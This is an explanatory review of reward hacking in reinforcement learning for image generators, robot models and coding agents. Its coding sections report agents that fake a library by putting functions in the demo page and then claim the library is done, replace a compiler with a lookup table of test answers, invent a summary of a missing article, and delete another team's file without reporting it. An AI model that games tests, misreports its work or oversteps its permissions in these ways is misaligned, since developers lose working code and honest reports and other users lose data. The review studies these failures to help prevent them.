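Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same credit for the reward, so many of its successors try to identify which steps were responsible for it. TreeGRPO, described in the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, branches several pictures from one partly finished picture and compares the results, which makes training 2.4 times faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists TempFlow-GRPO at 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. The reduction in steps is more meaningful than the extra 0.02, given how often GenEval's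 detector is wrong. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the group comparison but avoids the noisy sampler.

DiffusionNFT departs further from Flow-GRPO. It adds noise to finished pictures and trains the network to predict the way back, as in ordinary training, but uses the reward to decide which pictures to move towards. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out its two predictions:

*v*⁺ = (1 − β) × old prediction + β × new prediction

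*v*⁻ = (1 + β) × old prediction − β × new prediction

Training minimises *r* × (error of *v*⁺)² + (1 − *r*) × (error of *v*⁻)², where *r* is the reward, from 0 to 1. For a good picture, *r* is near 1 and the new prediction moves towards it. For a bad one, training fits the mirrored prediction *v*⁻ to the picture, which pushes the new prediction away. This method needs no step probabilities or added randomness, and *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO.

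A faster training method also leads the model to exploit a scorer's weaknesses sooner. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that models trained with DiffusionNFT, too, drifted towards plain white backgrounds unless an extra penalty was added.

### One generator trained on different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro separately on four rewards: the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, both together, and ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt.

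Training on the detector or ORM raised scores for requested content but lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference. The pictures became simple scenes centred on the named objects. Training on HPS had the opposite effect, producing vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. The scores in that run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier results, but some of the oversaturation remained.

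All four versions drew malformed things, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one malformed, and checked which picture each reward scored higher:

| Reward | Sound picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
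| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and the detector have similar accuracies but fail in different ways. HPS scored the malformed picture higher in nearly half the pairs, so it can reward a defect. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, and a tie provides no training signal to avoid the defect.

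ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. They used about 200 example pictures to refine the wording of a question about unrealistic artifacts, which they put to a vision-language model. The reward is the probability that it answers "no". They then repeated the training with this reward added. GPT-4o judged the results on a separate benchmark, and these are the scores for the larger Janus-Pro model, without and then with ArtifactReward:

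| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

ArtifactReward improved realism every time but usually lowered aesthetics somewhat, and it did little to improve consistency with the prompt. On the smaller Janus-Pro model, all four original rewards improved all three scores, so a weak generator can improve overall even when trained with a flawed reward.

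### Better lettering, worse pictures

Wang and colleagues showed what such a trade-off looks like to people. They took 20 prompts for scenes containing text and had 21 people compare pictures from four versions of FLUX.1-dev: the untrained model, two stages of Flow-GRPO training on a text reader's score, and their own method, GDRO. For each prompt, people chose the best picture on three separate criteria, or called a tie between the trained versions:

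| Version and text-reader score | Best match to prompt | Best quality | Best text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 0.58 | 26.67% | 33.10% | 1.90% |
| GDRO, 0.87 | 33.10% | 33.81% | 5.48% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.87 | 16.90% | 17.86% | 3.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.95 | 9.52% | 8.09% | 6.19% |
| Tie between trained versions | 13.81% | 7.14% | 82.62% |

People chose among four pictures, so if the votes left after ties had been split evenly, each version would have received about 21.5% for matching the prompt. The version with the best text-reader score received less than half of that. Its better score also made little difference to people, who usually saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained versions.

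The text reader does best with large, upright letters. It gave only 0.50 to one picture whose slanted lettering looked correct to a human. The reward covered only the text, and the generator trained with Flow-GRPO learned to enlarge and straighten the lettering until it crowded out other things the prompt had requested. In one picture, a map turned into a giant banner.

The problem was slow to appear in an automatic check. UnifiedReward's score for how well images matched the prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.26 for the untrained model to 3.29 at the first Flow-GRPO stage, although people already preferred the untrained model by 26.67% to 16.90%. The score fell only at the second stage, to 3.12. On GenEval prompts it never fell, even as backgrounds disappeared, because those prompts name objects and don't describe a setting.

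The test used only twenty prompts, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. Still, the gap between the untrained model and the 0.95 version was large, at 112 votes to 40.

### Remedies and their costs

**Staying close to the original.** The penalty in Flow-GRPO's fifth step is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here grows with the squared difference between the predictions of the trained and original networks. Liu and colleagues reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with and without it. DeQA, an automatic quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. The penalty makes training slower, though. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compared versions after 2,000 steps:

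| Training on GenEval's reward | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO penalises only the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other models. It also updates the reference model periodically and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO still loses a little quality on HPSv3, which is the fairest measure in the table because GARDO doesn't use it in training. The method also needs two extra scorers reliable enough to show when the reward is wrong.

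*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the KL penalty than Liu and colleagues. In its experiments, reward hacking was similar with and without the penalty once both versions reached the same reward, so the penalty had only delayed the problem. The two studies used different training methods, so a developer can't assume that a penalty that worked with one method will work with another.

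Continuing ordinary training on selected pictures also helps preserve a generator's image quality. GDRO does this with the highest-scoring picture in each group. Real photographs could serve the same purpose without carrying over the generator's own faults, but they would pull it towards photographic styles.

**Using several rewards.** In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with DiffusionNFT, using rewards from a preference model and two checklists, one for requested content and one for unwanted additions. The second checklist applies only to prompts that call for a strict reading. Further checks look for known ways of gaming the rewards, such as adding garbled text nobody asked for or making the picture more photorealistic than the original model's picture for the same prompt.

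If a check detects a trick, it cancels any positive preference reward. A normalised reward of 1.2 becomes 0, while −0.5 stays at −0.5. The generator gets no extra reward for passing the check.

This raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 points in blind votes on the Arena leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. But the preference model was trained on about 5 million earlier Arena votes, which reflect both how good a picture looks and how closely it follows the prompt. So the result shows that Arena users liked the new pictures better, but not how much better the pictures followed their prompts. The recipe also needed about 208,000 checklist questions for 10,000 prompts.

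A weighted sum of scores takes less compute but can slow learning. When He and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to text accuracy and the rest to two quality scores, text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO.

Stopping training early requires no extra work, and in the GDRO study Flow-GRPO's earlier stage did better in human evaluation than its later one. But the earlier stage had already fallen behind the untrained model. Stopping early also means missing skills that appear late in training, such as the spatial relations in Zhang and Liu's experiments.

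Pref-GRPO replaces each picture's score with the share of its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons, which avoids magnifying tiny differences between scores. Comparing every pair in a group of 24 takes 276 judgements, or 552 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. He and colleagues tried no longer dividing by the standard deviation, which takes less computation. Training on GenEval's reward lowered HPSv3 from 9.70 to 6.73 with the division and to 6.91 without it, so magnified noise explains little of the drop in that experiment.

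### Monitoring a training run

An average can rise while many pictures get worse. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, therefore count the share of pictures that beat the original model's on every score, and the share that lose on every score. With their own method, 47.98% of pictures improved on two scores at once but only 17.10% on all four. A monitoring procedure can combine these counts with the checks above:

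1. Before training, choose at least two scores that play no part in the reward or its penalties. One should cover prompt requirements that the reward ignores, and another should cover realism or malformed objects. Test both on pairs of good and bad pictures that people have labelled.
2. Set aside a few hundred prompts that describe settings and styles as well as objects. Generate several pictures for each with the original model, and save the starting noise.
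3. At regular intervals, generate new pictures from the same noise. Record the reward, the separate scores, the variety within each prompt, and the shares of pictures that improved or worsened on every score.
4. Look at a random sample and at the pictures with the highest rewards. Check for oversized text, missing backgrounds, malformed objects and a single repeated style.
5. If the reward rises while a separate score or the variety falls at two checks in a row, pause. Return to the last checkpoint before the fall, and change the reward or the penalty before continuing.
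6. Use one separate score to choose the final checkpoint and keep another for the final test, since choosing by a score also favours its mistakes.
7. Have people compare the chosen version with the original without knowing which is which, and ask about faithfulness and quality separately. Include the best of eight pictures from the original, to see whether training achieved more than selection would have.

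## Training robots to heed the instruction

Robot models often neglect the instruction because most training scenes come with only one task, so the picture alone predicts the movement. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LangForce* by training a robot model without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. On LIBERO it scored between 86.0% and 99.6% on three of the four suites. On the fourth, the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with instructions. Unlike the models that Fang and colleagues tested without instructions, this one had never received any, so a missing instruction couldn't have disrupted it.

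Information theory puts a limit on what such data can teach:

information the action carries about the words, given the picture ≤ uncertainty about the words, given the picture

If each scene comes with one instruction, the right-hand side is zero. Four equally common instructions per scene would raise it to two bits.

### Several tasks in one scene

The obvious remedy is to record more tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, created 59 new tasks in LIBERO scenes by changing the object, the destination, the description of which bowl to take, or the action. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the 40 original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. When only the destination changed, it failed all 260 runs. Hou and Zhao then trained it further on scripted demonstrations of some of the new tasks:

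| New tasks in training | Original tasks in training | Success on those new tasks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 40 | 0% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% shows that π0.5 can learn the movement, but a robot that always did that one task would score just as well. Adding the original tasks cut the 28% to 4%. Part of that drop may be due to less practice on the new tasks, which went from five of six tasks to five of 45 while the number of training steps stayed the same.

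Across all 59 new tasks, the model in the last row scored 20.4%, slightly below its starting score. Success with changed destinations rose only from 0% to 5.0%, and success on the original tasks fell to 85.5%.

A larger effort by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) had better results. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, they generated demonstrations in which different tasks start from identical images, and used them to train a world action model, which predicts future video as well as movements. The success rate in scenes not used for training rose from 11.05% to 47.76%.

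Robot data can also allow the opposite shortcut, when each instruction always goes with the same movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a remedy that changes the layout but keeps the instruction, for example by mirroring the scene and the recorded path. This raised π0.5's success with swapped object positions from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each version, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

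The new layout has to look different in the camera image. When the researchers mirrored one suite from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the model lacked the visual cues to select the right movement. Its success rate on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, fixed this.

### Rewarding actions that depend on the words

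Recording new demonstrations is expensive, so Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They want the model to favour actions that are likelier with the instruction than without it:

log-likelihood ratio = log [π(*a* | *v*, *l*) / p(*a* | *v*)]

Here *a* is the action, *v* the picture and *l* the instruction. Suppose that, without an instruction, a robot would reach for the butter with probability 0.1. If "fetch the butter" raises that probability to 0.6, the log ratio for reaching for the butter is log 6, or about 1.8. If the instruction changes nothing, the log ratio is log 1, or 0. By Bayes' rule, the log ratio also equals log p(*l* | *a*, *v*) − log p(*l* | *v*), which is how much easier the action makes it to guess the instruction.

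The model reads its input from left to right, and each token can draw only on what came before it. Lian and colleagues add 64 special tokens that drive the movement. Placed between the picture and the instruction, these tokens give a prediction from the picture alone. Placed after both, they give the full prediction. Training minimises:

0.7 × movement error with the words + 0.3 × movement error without them − 0.1 × ratio term

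The ratio term compares how well the model predicts the instruction's words with and without the special tokens. This doesn't match the formula above, because the special tokens come before the instruction in this comparison and so can't contain anything about it that the picture lacks. The term may help the model use what it sees, but it doesn't directly reward movements for depending on the instruction.

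The method helps, though the reason is uncertain. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks unlike the training scenes, it raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%, while the special tokens alone raised it only to 57.5%. A test with four vegetables in one real scene is better evidence of instruction following, because the robot had to pick the right one. It succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with the method and 71 with the ordinary model. With a block in a colour absent from training, it succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials with the method and 2 with the ordinary model.

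Ji and colleagues train the missing skill more directly. They pair each recorded image with alternative instructions and mark where the named object is. During training, a small added layer learns to predict from the network's internal state which parts of the image belong to that object. They remove the layer after training, and the method needs no new demonstrations. On LIBERO-CF, one model's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and the share of runs in which it touched the requested object rose from 14.4% to 90.3%. The best model succeeded in 74.6% of runs and touched the requested object in 89.2%. These gains are much larger than those from other remedies on that benchmark, but they come from world action models, and ordinary vision-language-action models may respond differently.

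### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

A developer can also leave the model as it is and amplify the instruction's effect while the robot is running. Counterfactual action guidance, from Fang and colleagues, predicts each movement twice, with the instruction and without it, and combines the two:

*a* = *a*_without + *w* × (*a*_with − *a*_without)

Suppose the soup is 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the butter is 5 cm to the left. Without an instruction, the model predicts a movement of 10 cm to the right. When told to fetch the butter, it predicts 4 cm to the right, which reaches neither object. With *w* = 1.5, the result is 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10), or 1 cm to the right. With *w* = 2.5, the gripper reaches the butter, and with *w* = 3 it overshoots by 3 cm. If the instruction does not change the prediction, changing *w* has no effect.

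Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5. The prediction without an instruction can come from π0.5 itself or from a second model trained only on pictures and movements:

| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task | Memory | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 8.5 GB | 80 ms |
| Guidance, same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% | 8.5 GB | 127 ms |
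| Guidance, second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% | 16.5 GB | 133 ms |

With the second model, completions of the old task fell by 24.7 points, but completions of the requested one rose by only 8.5. Guidance is evidently better at stopping the model from doing the old task than at getting it to do the new one. OpenVLA-OFT, whose movements depend least on the words, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

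Guidance helps when combined with a little new data. On four real tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 without guidance succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials after zero, one and two demonstrations per task. With guidance, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30.

### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the robot's attempts. Scoring thousands of attempts by hand is slow, so developers train a model to do it. That model must be trained on failures as well as successes, but most robot recordings are successful demonstrations.

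Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures out of successes in two ways. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so a robot that puts a pepper in a pot fails completely if the instruction was to clean the pot, and partly succeeds if it was to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. A vision-language model filtered the results, and people checked every example in the test set. The scores have five levels:

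1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement is unmet.
4. One minor requirement is unmet.
5. Every requirement is met.

The researchers chose this scale after comparing learned rewards in simulation. Robots learned faster from progress scores than from success-or-failure judgments, and a five-level scale worked about as well as a continuous one.

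The RoboReward paper trained two scorers on 45,072 examples and compared 22 models on 2,831 others, measuring each model's average distance from the correct level. RoboReward 8B had the smallest error, at 0.665 levels, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691, and the worst model had an error of 1.607. Much of the test data came from the same relabelling and clipping as the training data, which favours RoboReward. But RoboReward 8B also had a smaller error than GPT-5 mini, 0.768 compared with 0.862, on RoboArena runs that people had scored. When the artificial failures were left out of training, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

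A more accurate scorer also trained better robots. Across three simulated tasks, the correlation between a scorer's accuracy and the robot's eventual success was 0.83. The researchers then trained a real arm on two tasks and tested each result 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
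| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be partly chance, but the gains over the untrained robot are large.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better instruction following. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports that a driving model trained this way still had no success on paired instructions, and recommends training on several feasible behaviours from matched scenes.

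### Why false acceptance does more harm

Average error treats a score that is too high like one that is too low, but they affect training differently. Suppose 20% of a robot's attempts succeed, 20% do the right thing to the wrong object, and 60% achieve nothing. One scorer rejects half the successes and every failure. Another accepts every success and half the wrong-object attempts. These are the average rewards minus the mean over all attempts:

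| Scorer | Success | Wrong object | Nothing achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects half the successes | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Accepts half the wrong-object attempts | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The first scorer slows learning but still teaches the robot the right behavior. The second reinforces wrong-object attempts along with successes. False rejection is as serious only when the scorer rejects nearly every success, leaving the robot almost nothing to learn from.

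Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training it succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training changed those rates as follows:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
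| Simulator's own check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have been pleased with all three. On a real robot arm, the versions trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32. When training penalises departures from the original behaviour, the best possible result is:

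new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

A larger β keeps the robot closer to what it did before. If every run had its group's average score, a β of 0.5 would give about 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to the measured 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer runs can become more common without outscoring successes, because they only have to outscore the attempts they replace, most of which achieved nothing.

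This suggests a check before training, in which the developer runs the untrained robot a few hundred times, labels the attempts at the wrong object, and compares their average score with that of the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores the new images. The robot then gets no reward for opening the upper drawer. With this change, Robometer training raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer runs by only 1.9.

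### Practising in a predicted world

Attempts on real robots are slow, so several groups in 2026 trained robots inside world models, which are simulators that predict images. A world model may show a success that would not happen in reality, which adds another source of false acceptance. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that one such model, Ctrl-World, often did this.

The cause is again a shortage of failures in the training data. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, replayed 20 failed interactions in a version of Ctrl-World trained further on expert demonstrations, and it predicted success in 11. After they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, it predicted success in 1. The number of real successes it predicted as failures rose from 2 to 4 of 30, but those errors do less harm here. The method trains the robot to copy imagined attempts that the scorer accepts, so an accepted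 failure becomes a bad example, while the world model can easily replace a rejected success. They therefore set a strict cut-off for acceptance. Over two rounds, each with 50 real and 500 imagined attempts per type of task, π0.5's success rate on a real arm rose by 39.2 points, of which the imagined attempts accounted for 11.6.

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed only three real demonstrations of each target task. Their world model learned from existing robot data and about four hours of people moving objects without a set task. Whenever the scorer accepted an imagined attempt, the software replayed the same movements with fresh random noise and discarded the attempt if the scorer rejected the replay. This check raised average success in simulation from 49.4% to 52.3%. On a real arm, the whole method raised success from 50.0% to 71.7%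 over 120 trials. The replay can't catch a mistake that the scorer makes both times, such as accepting the wrong object. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives unreliable imagined attempts less weight instead of discarding them.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | New data | Extra computation | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks per scene | About 150 demonstrations per new task in *LangGap* | Further training | Changed destinations, and losses on old tasks |
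| LangForce's objective | None | Slightly slower training | Most attempts with an unfamiliar colour |
| Marking the named object | Alternative instructions and object outlines | An added layer during training | Robot reaches the object but doesn't finish |
| Counterfactual action guidance | None | About 1.6 times as long per prediction | Missing skills, and models that barely react to words |
| Reinforcement learning on real attempts | Scored attempts | Repeated trials and updates | Wrong-object attempts that the scorer accepts |
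| Reinforcement learning in a world model | Varied robot data and a few demonstrations | About two days on eight H200 GPUs in Wang and colleagues' simulated tests | Imagined successes |

Guidance is the easiest method to try, and its result helps diagnose the problem. If the robot then reaches for the right object, the model was already using the words, but too weakly. If nothing changes, the model probably needs data or a training objective that makes its actions depend on the words. Reinforcement learning fits best after that, because it relies on rewarding correct attempts, so the robot must already make some.

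These remedies mainly address which task the robot does. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tests whether robots also follow instructions about how to do it, such as corrections during the task. The corrections generally failed to raise success rates, and frequent corrections lowered them substantially.

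## Training coding agents on tests and rubrics

Coding agents have an advantage over robots in training because software can run thousands of tests on each attempt at almost no cost. Usually, the agent attempts a task and receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training then makes passing attempts more likely, either by comparing a group of attempts, as in GRPO, or by training the model to copy only the attempts that passed.

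This does produce better programmers. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 36 billion parameters on 500 of its own passing attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 28.0% to 36.6%. But the reward covers only what the tests check. Here are four attempts at one task:

| Tests | User's rules | Final report | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
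| Pass | Kept | Accurate | 1 | +1 |
| Pass | Edited a forbidden file | Accurate | 1 | +1 |
| Fail | Kept | Admits the failure | 0 | −1 |
| Fail | Kept | Claims success | 0 | −1 |

Training encourages the first two attempts equally and discourages the last two equally, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the file alone or admitting that it failed. In real sessions, developers complain most about agents that change files they should have left alone or don't admit failure.

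Training can also make a fault more common even when the fault itself isn't rewarded. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its attempts, and breaking the rule raises its chance of passing the tests from 50% to 80%. Rule-breaking attempts then make up 15% of those that pass. If the agent learns to break the rule at that rate and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 22%.

### A library that nothing uses

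In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a data table written for the web framework React and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. A library is code for other programs to call, so the tests need a demonstration page that uses it, where they can click and check what happens.

The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts without access to the tests and three in which it could run all 222, with a prompt that described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In three more attempts, the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance. The agents could see the tests' names and results but never their code.

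The researchers then examined four functions in each result: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. They checked whether the library provided each function and whether the demonstration page used it:

| Agent | Access to tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions missing or unused, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165–189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222 | 0 |
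| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148–173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 161–222 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 221–222 | 10 |

In the failures, the agent had written the function directly into the demonstration page. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in two results that had each scored 222. GPT-5.5's version still passed all 29 resizing tests, while Claude's failed 12 of them. Another GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its closing message listed reusable table parts among the finished work.

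Access to the tests improved behaviour. Four of Claude's six runs with access passed all 222 tests and kept the library intact, although they left out the packaging file and unit tests that Claude had supplied when working without access. GPT-5.5's score of 161 came from a run in which it had access to the tests but never executed them. It built a genuine but incomplete library, much like those from the runs without access.

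The zeros in the table make the contrast look sharper than it is. Agents without the tests built no demonstration page, so they had nowhere to put a duplicate function. The researchers wrote pages for them afterwards. Twelve of the 20 failures were functions that existed in the library but went unused, which couldn't have happened in the runs without tests. The other eight were missing from the library. The study shows that this can happen, but it covers only one task, so it can't establish how often.

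### Visible and hidden tests for whole systems

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems from written specifications. The smallest is a parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Visible tests try each feature separately, and hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The measure is:

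gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. A search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, and some versions of that program used the visible score to choose which code to keep. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was still 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Several things affected the gap:

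| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much code | The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points |
| Stronger model | Smaller on average, but never zero |
| More search steps | No reliable reduction, and sometimes an increase |
| Visible tests that combine features | From 35 to 9 points for an SQL database, 25 points wider for a C compiler, little change on several other tasks |

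Code size is only a rough guide, since it explained about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates code written in C. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers instead of compiling the code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

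Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. An agent could make that mistake without trying to exploit the tests, and weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. The gap is better understood as the amount by which visible tests overstate how well the code works, whatever the cause.

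A coding agent's program can pass a smaller share of hidden tests than visible ones even when the agent doesn't game the tests. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler that passed a suite of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid C. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected.

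### Evidence that training is a cause

Both studies only observed agents that were already trained, so the idea that training on tests caused this behavior is an inference. Prompts and search also contribute. Removing the warning coincided with more unused libraries, and a search program chose the lookup table.

More direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, as Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did with four pairs of open-weight models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They define specification gaming as an action that scores well but that the developers or users didn't intend. In two of their eight settings, the model has to solve a programming problem with one incorrect test, and it games the specification if its program passes all the tests, including the incorrect one. In a third, the model has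 to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and it games the specification if it invents a summary of the missing article.

All four models gamed their tasks more often after training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301%, or about fourfold, in the three settings the researchers class as coding. The model with the smallest overall increase had already learned, before this training, from the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning.

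These results support a causal link but don't isolate the effect of the tests, because the training also included mathematics and, for some models, rewards from learned scorers. Some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase in gaming reflects greater skill. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar tricks in training or had learned a general style of reasoning that makes tricks easier to find.

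Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite a study in which a 1% rate of cheating in the copied examples led to severe cheating once reinforcement learning began. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models generated during training, including a decision to have the program return success immediately when its input is empty.

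### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as forms of cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

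These eight rates come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

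Reinforcement learning is standard at the leading companies, so the low cheating rates suggest that it doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often. They don't show which part of the training kept the rates low. They also can't be compared with SpecBench's gaps, which can include requirements that an agent missed through lack of skill rather than by cheating.

How often a model cheats also depends on what it is told. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. A developer who gives agents that instruction should therefore measure cheating with it in place.

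### Adding a rubric to the test result

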